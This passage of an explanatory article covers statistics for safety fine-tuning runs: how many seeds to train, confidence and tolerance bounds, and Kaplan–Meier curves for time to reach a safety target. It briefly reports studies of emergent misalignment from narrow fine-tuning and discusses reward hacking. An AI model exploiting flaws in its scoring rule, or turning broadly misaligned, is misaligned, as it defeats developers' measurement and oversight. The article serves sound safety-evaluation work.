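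Other evidence suggests that the model and the data matter more than luck. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task to look for a different solution. They found no strong run that learned the task as well and stayed better aligned. If runs reached safe or unsafe solutions at random, some of theirs should probably have reached the safe one.

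The effect can also be very weak. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dickson in which well under 1% of open models' responses were misaligned. At rates that low, a few misaligned responses could make one seed look different from another by chance.

### How far the capability results carry over

The mechanism behind the capability splits could easily apply to safety training, because it only requires training data that two different rules fit equally well. The chat formatting that Liu and colleagues studied allows a second rule of this kind, but their three seeds all lost a similar amount of safety without the formatting. Even when two rules are available, every run may learn the same mixture of them.

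Zhao and colleagues' experiments also involved more randomness than most safety training does. Their models started from random weights, or had random weights in important layers, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a finished model starts every run with the same abilities. The shared starting point probably makes splits less common, but McCoy and colleagues found very large differences between runs even when nearly all of the starting weights were the same in every run.

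Existing safety studies would often miss a split between runs, since three seeds can easily all succeed by chance. Averaging over prompts can also hide a split if each run fails completely on a different handful of prompts. For example, Chang and colleagues report that in the 150-model study, the most effective attack wording was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Developers should therefore look at results for each type of harm as well as the overall rate.

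Learned reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the rule that scores its answers, may divide runs into clearly separate groups. Reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only after the model tries it by chance, so a run that finds the exploit early could end up very different from one that never does. This is an inference from how the training works, and testing it would require many runs of one recipe.

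### Reporting a split and looking for an early sign

The developer should plot every run as a separate dot, because a bar with an error range would hide the two groups. She can then report the share of runs in each group and the group's typical score: "Eight of ten runs had a violation rate of about 1%, and two had a rate of about 40%." Ten runs give only a rough idea of those shares, since the true share of high-violation runs could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

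The developer shouldn't rely on an automatic rule to find outliers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and looked for runs whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. It found two, both at the largest size, 410 million parameters. The same rule would find no outliers in the developer's ten runs, because the two bad runs raise the standard deviation so much that they are only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean.

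The two outliers in *PolyPythias* were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error. To look for an earlier sign, van der Wal and colleagues computed simple statistics of each checkpoint's weights, such as their overall size, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through these states in order, but the two outliers left one state too early and later returned to a previous one. They began to depart from the usual order long before their accuracy dropped.

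The sign was much clearer in hindsight. The team could not reliably predict a run's final accuracy until the run had completed at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps, so stopping a bad run at that point would save only about 16% of its compute.

A run that seems to have failed may also just need more training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined the same family of models and found that some abilities appear abruptly, at random times in training, when a model learns which earlier words to attend to. With enough resources, the developer can continue a few failing runs past the usual stopping point to see whether they eventually succeed.

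For emergent misalignment, testing behaviour during training looks more dependable than inspecting the weights. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that proposed internal signs, including abrupt changes in the LoRA weights, do not consistently track misaligned behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout training and found that models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. But the last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B was at step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a stopping point chosen from the first run would have been too late for the second.

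Any sign that she picks after seeing the results may separate the groups by luck. There are 45 ways to choose two runs out of ten, so a meaningless measurement has a 2 in 45 chance of putting both failing runs at the top or both at the bottom. If she tries 20 independent measurements, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 2/45)²⁰ ≈ 0.60.

She therefore has to settle on the sign and its cutoff, then check them on new runs. If they still identify bad runs, she can use them to stop those runs early, and that screening becomes part of the recipe. Her report should include the number of runs it stopped. If it stops one run in five, she will need to start an average of 1.25 runs for each one she finishes.

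## Choosing the number of runs and stating confidence

The number of training runs a developer needs depends on what she wants to claim. If ten runs out of ten meet her safety target, she can say with 95% confidence that at least 74% of new runs will meet it. With three out of three, that figure falls to 37%, and raising it to 95% takes 59 runs without a failure. Using each run's score, instead of only whether it met the target, can support a similar claim with fewer runs, but only if the scores follow a normal distribution, which a handful of runs can't confirm.

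### An exact bound from a count of successes

A recipe's *success probability* is the probability that a new run meets the safety target within the training budget. After ten successes out of ten, the obvious estimate is 100%. But a recipe with a success probability of 0.8 would also give ten out of ten 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time, so the developer can't rule it out. At 0.7 the chance is under 3%. The lower *confidence bound* is the value in between at which the chance is exactly 5%:

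p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74.

If all *n* runs succeed, the 95% lower confidence bound on the recipe's success probability is 0.05^(1/*n*). The 95% means that if many developers used this procedure on their own recipes, at least 95% of them would get a bound no higher than their recipe's true success probability.

Clopper and Pearson published the general version in 1934. With *s* successes in *n* runs, the bound is the value of p that solves

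Σ (from *k* = *s* to *n*) C(*n*, *k*) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05.

The left side is the chance of getting at least *s* successes. Eight successes in ten runs give a lower bound of 0.49. Recipes A and B each succeeded in four of five runs, which gives a lower bound of 0.34, so the count alone can't show that either one succeeds more often than it fails.

The same equation gives the number of runs to plan. This table lists the smallest number that supports each claim at 95% confidence:

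| Claimed success probability | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A good recipe can easily fail the smallest of these plans, which requires 59 successes in 59 runs. If the recipe's true success probability is 99%, its chance of passing is only 0.99⁵⁹, or 55%. The same recipe would have a 76% chance of passing a plan that allows one failure in 93 runs, and an 87% chance with a plan that allows two failures in 124.

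The developer has to pick the plan before seeing any results. Suppose she does 59 runs and carries on to 93 if exactly one fails. This gives her two chances to make the claim, so if the true success probability is exactly 95%, she will make it 7.5% of the time rather than 5%.

Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. For ten successes out of ten, its lower limit is 0.69. To get the one-sided 95% bound of 0.74, a researcher can request a two-sided 90% interval and use its lower limit.

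The usual formula for the margin of error, 1.96 × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / *n*), where p̂ is the observed share of successes, is unsuitable here because it gives a margin of zero when every run succeeds. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn about this for tests with few questions. In their simulations, intervals from this formula were too narrow even with 100 questions, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They studied questions that a model gets right or wrong, but the mathematics is the same for independent training runs that pass or fail.

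Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which is approximate but usually narrower, because the Clopper–Pearson interval tends to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval makes sense for comparing scores but seems a poor choice for a safety claim. Its one-sided 95% lower bound for ten successes out of ten is 0.79. A recipe whose success probability is just below 0.79 would produce ten successes 9% of the time, so the developer would overstate its reliability almost twice as often as the 5% she had promised.

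### What a prior has to assume

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each success probability was before the runs, and updates it with the results. The uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the updated distribution is Beta(*s* + 1, *f* + 1). If all *n* runs succeed, 95% of this distribution lies above 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), which is the exact bound for *n* + 1 successful runs.

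| Successful runs, no failures | Exact 95% bound | Bayesian 95% bound, uniform prior | Chance that the next run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 92% |
| 59 | 0.950 | 0.951 | 98% |

The last column, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), also follows from the uniform prior. It is the estimated probability that the next run will reach the property, which is what a developer with one more run to do wants to know. But it is a best guess, and she shouldn't present it as something she has shown.

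A stronger prior can make three runs appear sufficient. To claim a success probability of at least 95% after three successes, the developer could start from Beta(56, 1), which is the uniform prior plus 55 imaginary successes. Before training anything, she is already 95% sure that the success probability is above 94.8%. The three real runs raise that bound only to 95.05%, so the claim comes almost entirely from the prior.

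If she has 55 real successes with an earlier recipe, she should report those runs separately and say why she expects the new recipe to behave like the old one. A reader who disagrees can then rely on the three new runs alone. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors for much the same reason. They note that an informative prior gives tighter intervals, but the knowledge to justify it is usually missing or unreliable.

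### The error in an average score

Sometimes the developer wants to state the recipe's average violation rate. Each score she measures is the sum of the recipe's long-run average, this run's deviation from that average, and a measurement error. If the deviations have a standard deviation of σ_run and the errors σ_meas, and she evaluates each of *n* runs *m* times, the variance of her overall average is

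σ_run² / *n* + σ_meas² / (*n* × *m*).

More runs reduce both terms, while more evaluations per run reduce only the second. The square root of the total is the standard error.

Suppose σ_run is 3.4 points, about what Chang and colleagues found for models that differ in both pretraining and post-training. Suppose also that σ_meas is 1.4 points, roughly the noise from 1,300 single responses by a model that fails half the time.

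| Runs | Evaluations per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.7 points |
| 1 | 10 | 3.4 points |
| 3 | 1 | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 10 | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1 | 1.2 points |

Testing one model on ten times as many prompts barely reduces the error, and no number of prompts could bring it below 3.4 points. Adding two more training runs reduces it to 2.1 points.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) shows the same limit in real speech-recognition data. The researchers fine-tuned one model with six seeds and compared its error rates across speakers' accents, using the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's. They then enlarged the test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 and balanced the accents, one of which originally had only 51 recordings. The interval that reflects the choice of recordings became nine times narrower, but the standard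 deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

Extra evaluations are still worth something when they are cheap. For a fixed budget, the best number of evaluations per run is

(σ_meas / σ_run) × √(cost of a run / cost of an evaluation).

If a run costs 100 times as much as an evaluation, that comes to (1.4 / 3.4) × 10, or about four.

The developer can estimate both standard deviations from her own results. In the earlier table of refusal rates, runs A, B and C had averages of 98.0%, 94.8% and 96.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.62 points. Within each run, the three evaluations had a standard deviation of 0.37 points. Measurement noise therefore contributes 0.37²/3, or about 0.05, to the variance of the run averages. Subtracting this from the observed variance leaves 1.62² − 0.05 ≈ 2.57, so σ_run is about 1.60 points and nearly all of the spread between runs came from training.

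The variance formula assumes that measurement errors are independent across runs. Errors from randomly sampling responses meet this assumption, but a fixed set of prompts shifts every run's score in the same direction, and training more models won't correct that. The average score therefore applies only to those prompts, and generalizing it to others requires another variance term, which shrinks only with more prompts.

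Recent official guidance on error bars mostly concerns this part of the problem. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the US standards institute NIST, use mixed models, which are regressions that can separate several sources of variance and estimate how hard each question is. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST sought comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026. According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding claims beyond what a benchmark covers. Neither document is mainly about retraining, but a mixed model can easily include a term for the training run.

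### An interval for the average

Once the developer has the standard deviation *s* of her run averages, a 95% interval for the recipe's average is

average ± *t* × *s* / √*n*,

where *t* depends on the number of runs. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number grows. For runs A, B and C the margin is 4.30 × 1.62 / √3, or 4.0 points. The interval extends from 92.5% to an impossible 100.5%, which is a sign that three runs say little about this recipe and that a bell curve is a poor fit so close to 100%.

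Many papers calculate 95% confidence intervals using a multiplier of 1.96, regardless of the number of runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) does this too, although it explains that a standard deviation describes how much runs vary, while a confidence interval describes how precisely they estimate the average. With three runs, an interval calculated this way contains the true average only 81% of the time, and with five runs, 88%.

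Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that most published comparisons in reinforcement learning reported single averages and ignored the uncertainty from having only a few training runs. Researchers had cut the number of runs as benchmarks required more computation. Agarwal and colleagues recommended interval estimates, plots of the whole distribution of scores, and the *interquartile mean*, which averages the middle half of the scores. The first two suit a safety report well, but the interquartile mean doesn't, because it drops the worst quarter of the scores, and those may be the unsafe runs.

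### How poorly a few runs measure the spread

All of these calculations depend on the standard deviation, which is harder to estimate than the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is

*s* × √((*n* − 1) / χ²_high) to *s* × √((*n* − 1) / χ²_low),

where χ²_high and χ²_low cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of a chi-square distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs they are 7.38 and 0.051, which is where the very wide interval for DACE's three seeds came from.

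*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* is unusual in reporting this interval. The scores from its three seeds had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with an interval of 2.3 to 27.7. The table shows how the interval would shrink if more runs had given the same standard deviation.

| Runs | True value as a multiple of the measured one | Interval for a measured 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 | 2.3 to 27.7 |
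| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 2.6 to 12.6 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 3.0 to 8.0 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 3.3 to 6.4 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 3.5 to 5.9 |

Even these intervals may be too optimistic, since the one low-scoring seed could be a separate kind of failure rather than the low end of a bell curve. But a rough estimate is much better than none. The team had been interpreting effects of data and recipe from single runs, and every one of those effects was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between seeds. This test overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

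A developer who has trained several similar recipes can pool their variances. Five recipes with three runs each give 5 × 2 = 10 degrees of freedom, as many as eleven runs of one recipe. Pooling only works if the recipes have about the same spread across runs, which may not be true. When Ginjala and colleagues moved from 460 to 960 hours of training audio, the number of seeds they needed for one comparison fell from five to one.

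The developer also has to measure how much the safety score itself varies between runs. In the same study, the six seeds differed by only 0.04 percentage points of word error on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection. Someone who looked only at the ordinary validation score would have concluded the seed didn't matter.

### A bound on the average and a bound on future runs

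A recipe can be safe on average and still produce unsafe models. A confidence bound on the average converges to that average as the developer adds runs. A *tolerance bound* is a limit meant to cover a stated share of future runs, with stated confidence. It does not converge to the average, because future runs will still vary however well the developer knows the recipe.

If scores follow a bell curve, the upper tolerance bound is the average plus *k* × *s*, where *s* is the sample standard deviation. For 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs fall below the bound, *k* is about 7.7 for three runs, 4.2 for five and 2.9 for ten. These factors come from the noncentral *t* distribution and are listed in statistical tables. They are large for small samples because *s* may be far below the true spread, and they fall toward 1.645, the value for a known average and spread.

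Suppose the developer's runs have an average violation rate of 1.2% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and her limit is 2%.

| Runs | 95% upper bound on the average | *k* | 95% upper bound covering 95% of future runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7% | 7.66 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 4.20 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 2.91 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 2.40 | 1.9% |

With three runs, she can say that the average meets the limit, but she needs about 14 to say that 95% of future runs will. If she counted only passes and failures, she would need 59 successes. Using the scores requires fewer runs because they show how far below the limit the runs usually are.

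If she cares about a single future run, such as next month's retraining, she can use a *prediction bound*. It is the average plus *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*), where the one-sided *t* for ten runs is 1.83. Ten runs give a bound of 1.8%, which is within her limit. The procedure covers the next run 95% of the time, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the run after that.

Fourteen runs can replace 59 only if the scores follow a bell curve. The earlier recipe has a violation rate of about 1% in eight runs out of ten and 40% in the other two, so a developer who trains it three times has a 51% chance of seeing only good runs. If those runs score 0.9%, 1.0% and 1.1%, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the tolerance bound is 1.0 + 7.66 × 0.1, or about 1.8%. She would report that 95% of future runs will meet her limit, when a fifth of them will miss it with a violation rate of 40%. A normality test wouldn't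 reveal the problem, because none of the three scores comes from a bad run.

Violation rates near zero cause a milder problem. They can't go below zero but can go well above the average, so their distribution has a longer upper tail than a bell curve. Taking logarithms of the rates before calculating the bound often helps, if no run scores exactly zero.

The worst score among 59 runs is also a tolerance bound, and it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. If more than 5% of future runs would score worse than some value, the chance that 59 runs all stay at or below that value is less than 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%. The same reasoning gives 59 runs for pass-or-fail counts, so a developer who can't justify assuming a bell curve needs just as many runs with scores.

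### Comparing two recipes

To show that one recipe scores better than another, the developer needs enough runs of both. If their average scores really differ by Δ and each has a run-to-run standard deviation of σ, the number of runs per recipe is about

2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)².

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 if she wants to detect a real difference 80% of the time, or 1.28 if she wants to detect it 90% of the time.

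*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, calculates how many seeds are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gain when the standard deviation is 5 points. A 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per recipe, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. The guide warns that the standard deviation has to come from independent training runs. Standard deviations across prompts, or across nearby steps of one run, measure other kinds of variation.

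The calculated number of runs is only as reliable as the estimate of σ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* calculates that a 90% chance of detecting a 3.2-point difference would require about 40 seeds per recipe. If σ were 2.3 points, the lower end of its interval, 11 seeds would be enough, but at the upper end, 27.7 points, it would take almost 1,600. Ginjala and colleagues based their seed counts on six runs and describe them as right only to an order of magnitude. They interpret their largest count, 94, as more than anyone will train.

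Comparing success probabilities takes even more runs. The developer would need about 200 runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of showing that a change raises the success probability from 80% to 90%, so she is usually better off comparing the scores.

Sharing seeds between the two recipes, as Lu and colleagues did with their branches, lowers these numbers only if a seed affects both recipes similarly. Ginjala and colleagues used the same three seeds to train three versions of their speech model, which compressed the audio by different amounts. For one measure of the gap between ethnic groups, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation among the nine models and the compression for 8%. A seed that gave a wide gap in one version tended to give a wide gap in the others, so subtracting one version's gap from another's for each seed would remove most of the noise. For the gaps between age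 groups and between men and women, compression accounted for about 90% of the variation and the seed for less than 10%. The developer can tell whether sharing seeds would help by checking whether the two recipes' scores rise and fall together across seeds.

A very small *p*-value doesn't show that a result would hold across training runs if the test treats prompts as the sample. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven open models to answer sensitive questions more helpfully, and compared the methods prompt by prompt. Nearly all of the differences had a *p*-value below 0.001. This is strong evidence that the same models would also differ on similar prompts, but the test doesn't account for random variation between training runs. The improvement in most of the model families is better evidence about the method, since each model needed its own training run.

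### Which seeds to vary

The developer should vary whatever will be different the next time she trains. If she will always fine-tune the same base model on the same data, she can keep both fixed and vary the initial values of the added weights, the data order and the random choices made during training. Varying all three takes no more compute than varying one.

If next month's run will use newly collected examples, she should draw a new sample of data for each trial run too. If she will tune the learning rate again each time, each trial should include the tuning. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, described repeating all such steps in every run as the ideal way to compare two algorithms. They found that the sampling of data, the initial weights and the choice of settings all change results markedly. They also said that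 the full procedure takes too much computation to be practical, and this is still true for large models.

Most developers therefore repeat only the last part of training. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a late training stage with three seeds, all starting from the same partly trained model, and got accuracies of 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2%. It states that these figures "do not quantify full-pipeline seed variation". Ginjala and colleagues also started every run from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the data order and dropout. They expect results to vary more with training from scratch.

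Runs that share a base model are not independent draws from the whole recipe, because they all inherit whatever was lucky or unlucky about its pretraining. With *b* base models and *r* fine-tuning runs on each, the variance of the average is

σ_base² / *b* + σ_tune² / (*b* × *r*),

plus measurement noise. More fine-tuning runs reduce only the second term. With the variance shares that Chang and colleagues estimated, six models would give these standard errors:

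| Base models | Fine-tuning runs on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 points |
| 1 | 6 | 2.9 points |

Six runs on one base model are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent runs of the whole recipe, since (3.44 / 2.86)² ≈ 1.4.

The exact bounds for success counts have the same weakness. If the runs are independent, ten successes out of ten give a 95% lower bound of 0.74 on the success rate. If the base model alone determines whether fine-tuning succeeds, the ten runs amount to a single trial, and the bound drops to 0.05. The right bound is probably somewhere in between, but ten runs on one base model aren't enough to locate it. A researcher can still claim, with 95% confidence, that fine-tuning this base model succeeds at least 74% of the time, and should name the base model in the claim.

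## Reporting time to the property when some runs never reach it

A developer planning compute needs to know how long a run takes to reach the safety target, as well as how often runs reach it. Averaging the times doesn't work if some runs never reach the target, because those runs have no time to average. Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms have the same problem, and two of their tools suit safety training well. One is a curve showing the share of runs that have succeeded by each point in training, and the other is the expected compute needed if training is restarted until a run succeeds.

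Suppose the developer moves to a longer recipe that mixes safety examples into general instruction training. She runs it ten times, with a budget of 40 thousand steps per run, and tests the model every thousand steps. She counts a run as reaching the target at the first of three passes in a row, provided the model then passes one confirmation test on fresh prompts. (The calculations below leave out the two thousand steps of training between the first and third passes.) Eight runs reach the target, at 12, 14, 15, 15, 17, 18, 22 and 30 thousand steps. The other two are still failing at 40 thousand.

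### What to count as time

The developer could also count tokens, safety examples, compute or hours. Say each step uses 64 examples of about 500 tokens, eight of them safety examples. Her model has 8 billion parameters, and her machine completes two steps per second. This is what 17 thousand steps come to in each unit:

| Unit | Amount | What it depends on besides the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
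| Steps | 17,000 | Nothing, but the work in one step depends on the batch size |
| Tokens | 544 million | Batch size and length of the examples |
| Safety examples | 136,000 | Batch size and share of safety examples |
| Compute | About 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations | Number of tokens and size of the model |
| Wall-clock time | 2.4 hours | All of the above, plus the hardware and software |

The compute figure assumes six operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb. Steps, tokens and safety examples describe the method, and so does compute if she counts the operations training requires rather than the hours her processors were busy. Wall-clock time mostly describes the hardware, since a faster machine would shorten it without making the method any better at teaching safety.

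Benchmark designers choose units of time to suit what they want to compare. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes a platform for comparing algorithms that search for the lowest value of a mathematical function. The platform counts how many times an algorithm evaluates the function, because computing time also depends on the programming language, the coding style and the machine.

AlgoPerf uses wall-clock time. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), the paper that introduced it, explains that counting steps would be meaningless because each entrant can redefine a step. Wall-clock time also captures the benefit of using processors that would otherwise sit idle, but it requires all official timings to come from one type of machine.

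Training steps are a good unit for reporting time across repeated runs of one recipe, because each step takes about the same amount of computation. They would be unfair for comparing ordinary fine-tuning with a method like DACE, which also runs a second model to write adversarial prompts. Hoos and Stützle (1998), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, recommend counting a representative operation and converting the count into time when necessary. The developer can do this by reporting the number of steps, the contents of a batch, and the time per step on her machine.

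### Why the usual averages fail

MLPerf's rule of dropping the fastest and slowest runs before averaging doesn't work for these ten runs. It removes the run that took 12 thousand steps and one of the two failures. The other failure is among the remaining eight, so their average time is undefined.

If only one run had failed, the rule would produce a score that doesn't reveal the failure. For example, if one of the two failing runs had reached the target at 35 thousand steps, the score would be 20.75 thousand whether the other run failed or reached it at 36 thousand.

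The eight successful runs took 17.9 thousand steps on average. This average describes those runs correctly, but it would be the same if the developer had needed 80 runs to get those eight successes. Counting each failure as 40 thousand steps raises the average to 22.3 thousand, which is still too low because both failed runs would have needed more than 40 thousand steps.

In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) made the same substitution when comparing the speed of AlgoPerf submissions. They call it a best-case assumption for the submissions that failed. One submission ranked third in average speed-up despite having a valid time on only four of eight tasks.

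According to *Greedy Restart Schedules* (2025), some researchers enter a larger number as a penalty, such as a multiple of the budget. The developer's average would be 30.3 thousand steps with a penalty of twice the budget and 94.3 thousand with a penalty of ten times the budget, so the result would depend mostly on which multiple she picked.

### Building the curve

The two failing runs are censored, meaning their times to the target are unknown but longer than 40 thousand steps. Medical researchers often have data like this, because some patients are still alive when a study ends. They usually analyse it with the *Kaplan–Meier curve*, a method from 1958 that uses what is known about each censored case without requiring an exact time for it.

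The developer goes through the times in order. At each one, she divides the number of runs that reach the target by the number that were still trying just before, and subtracts the result from 1. Multiplying these fractions together gives the share of runs that have not yet reached the target:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …, for all the success times up to *t*,

where *d* is the number of runs that reach the target at a given time and *n* is the number still trying.

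| Thousand steps | Still trying | Reach the target | Fraction that continue | Not yet reached | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% | 10% |
| 14 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% | 20% |
| 15 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 60% | 40% |
| 17 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 50% | 50% |
| 18 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 40% | 60% |
| 22 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 30% | 70% |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 20% | 80% |

Plotting the last column gives a staircase that is flat between success times. Six of the ten runs have reached the target by 20 thousand steps, and eight by 40 thousand, where the curve ends. The median time is 17 thousand steps, the first point at which at least half the runs have succeeded. Some programs report 17.5 thousand, halfway between the fifth and sixth times. If fewer than half the runs had succeeded, she could say only that the median was more than 40 thousand.

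Ten runs don't determine the median very precisely. With about 89% confidence, the true median lies between the third and eighth times, which are 15 and 30 thousand steps. For 95% confidence, she has to use the second and ninth times. The ninth run never reached the target, so that interval starts at 14 thousand steps and has no known upper end.

### Runs that stop early

When every censored run lasts the full budget, as here, the curve is the number of successes so far divided by ten. The multiplication matters when some runs stop early. Suppose a hardware fault had ended one of the two failing runs at 16 thousand steps. Counting it as a failure would give a success rate of 80%, and leaving it out would give eight out of nine, or 89%. The Kaplan–Meier curve counts the run among those yet to reach the property until 16 thousand steps and then removes it. This leaves five runs in the count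 at 17 thousand steps instead of six, and the curve ends at 88%.

This is a fair estimate only if the reason for stopping has nothing to do with how the run was going. A power cut probably meets that condition. But if a developer stops a run because its safety score looks hopeless, and treats it like the one with the hardware fault, the curve will overstate her recipe's reliability. She should instead count it as a run that went the full 40 thousand steps without reaching the property, which brings the result back to 80%.

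### What the curve adds to a mean

Hoos and Stützle recommended reporting the whole curve, which they call the *run-time distribution*, for search algorithms that involve chance. In their example, the mean and standard deviation of the running time are both 100 seconds, and the question is how long to wait for a 99% chance of a solution. The best guarantee is 10,000 seconds using the mean alone, and 1,100 seconds using the standard deviation as well. If the times follow an exponential distribution, as they often do for such algorithms, the answer is about 460 seconds.

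Hoos and Stützle consider the mean time basically meaningless for a user with a deadline and recommend the probability of finishing in time instead. With a budget of 40 thousand steps, this probability is the success probability from the previous section.

Two curves can also cross, so which recipe looks better can depend on the budget. In another of their examples, one algorithm was ahead for about the first 120 steps, but its success rate levelled off at about 9% while the other's kept rising. A safety recipe could also level off if some runs settle into a solution that more training won't fix. The developer's curve is flat after 30 thousand steps, but with only two runs left, she can't tell whether they would reach the property with more training.

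The final scores of the two runs may help explain why they missed the limit. A violation rate of 2.2% against a limit of 2% suggests a run needed a little more time, whereas a rate of 40% suggests something went wrong. Kasimbeg and colleagues saw near misses when AlgoPerf submissions trained ResNet-50. Only one submission reached the target reliably, but three others reached it in at least one of their five studies and fell just short in the rest.

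Part of the reason may be how the organisers set the targets. They trained their best configuration 20 times and used the median of each run's best score as the validation target, so about half of those runs missed it. Submissions had a third more time than these runs, but with a target so close to the typical result, whether a run reaches it still depends a lot on chance.

### When the model is tested only at intervals

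A recorded time of 17 thousand steps means only that the model crossed the limit between the tests at 16 and 17 thousand. Statisticians call this *interval censoring*. With a test every thousand steps, the recorded times are about 500 steps too late on average, which hardly matters here.

Less frequent testing would matter more. If the developer tested only every 5 thousand steps, the eight times would become 15, 15, 15, 15, 20, 20, 25 and 30 thousand. Their average would rise from 17.9 to 19.4 thousand, and the median from 17 to 20 thousand, even though the models were the same. She should then report the median as "between 15 and 20 thousand steps". Anyone comparing two recipes should test both at the same intervals, because otherwise the one with fewer tests will look slower.

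If the intervals differ between runs, a researcher can use Turnbull's method, a 1976 extension of the Kaplan–Meier curve that accepts a range of times instead of a single time. The method assumes that a safety score crosses the limit once and stays past it, which isn't always true.

### The expected cost of restarting

Often a developer just needs one model that meets the target. If a run hasn't succeeded by the end of its budget, she discards the model and starts again with a new seed. Her expected total cost, E, depends on the success probability *p*, the mean time of successful runs T and the budget B. With probability *p* the first run succeeds and costs T on average. Otherwise it costs B, and she is back where she started, with the same expected cost ahead of her:

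E = p × T + (1 − p) × (B + E).

Solving for E gives

E = T + ((1 − p) / p) × B.

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the average number of failed runs before the first success. For the ten runs, *p* is estimated at 0.8, so the fraction is 0.25 and

E = 17.9 + 0.25 × 40 = 27.9 thousand steps.

Dividing the total steps across all ten runs, 223 thousand, by the eight successes gives the same figure. Optimisation researchers call it the *expected running time*, and it is a standard score on the COCO platform.

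Some papers use a shortcut that divides the mean time of successful runs by the success rate. As *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) points out, this assumes that failed runs take as long as successful ones. The developer's failed runs take more than twice as long, so the shortcut would underestimate the expected time by about 5,500 steps. Neither the shortcut nor the full calculation works when no run succeeds. *Greedy Restart Schedules* treats the expected time as infinite in that case, but reporting zero successes out of ten is more informative because it puts a 95% upper bound of 0.26 on the success probability.

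The expected number of training steps is an average, and few developers will need exactly that many. To see the spread, Hansen and colleagues simulate restarts by drawing recorded runs at random, with replacement, until they draw a successful one, and adding up the lengths. For example, if they draw a failed run of 40 thousand steps and then a successful run of 22 thousand, the total is 62 thousand. The first draw succeeds 80% of the time, and the total is then at most 30 thousand steps. The other 20% of the time, the total is at least 52 thousand.

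The estimate is also uncertain because the success rate is uncertain. If the true success probability were at its lower bound of 0.49, reaching the property would take almost 60 thousand steps on average. Hansen and colleagues warn that large differences can easily be due to chance when successes are few. Even four successes in 15 runs are not significantly better than none in 15 at the 5% level.

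### How the budget changes the answer

Every failed run costs the full budget, so the expected cost depends on where the developer sets it. She can recalculate it for shorter budgets from the same ten runs:

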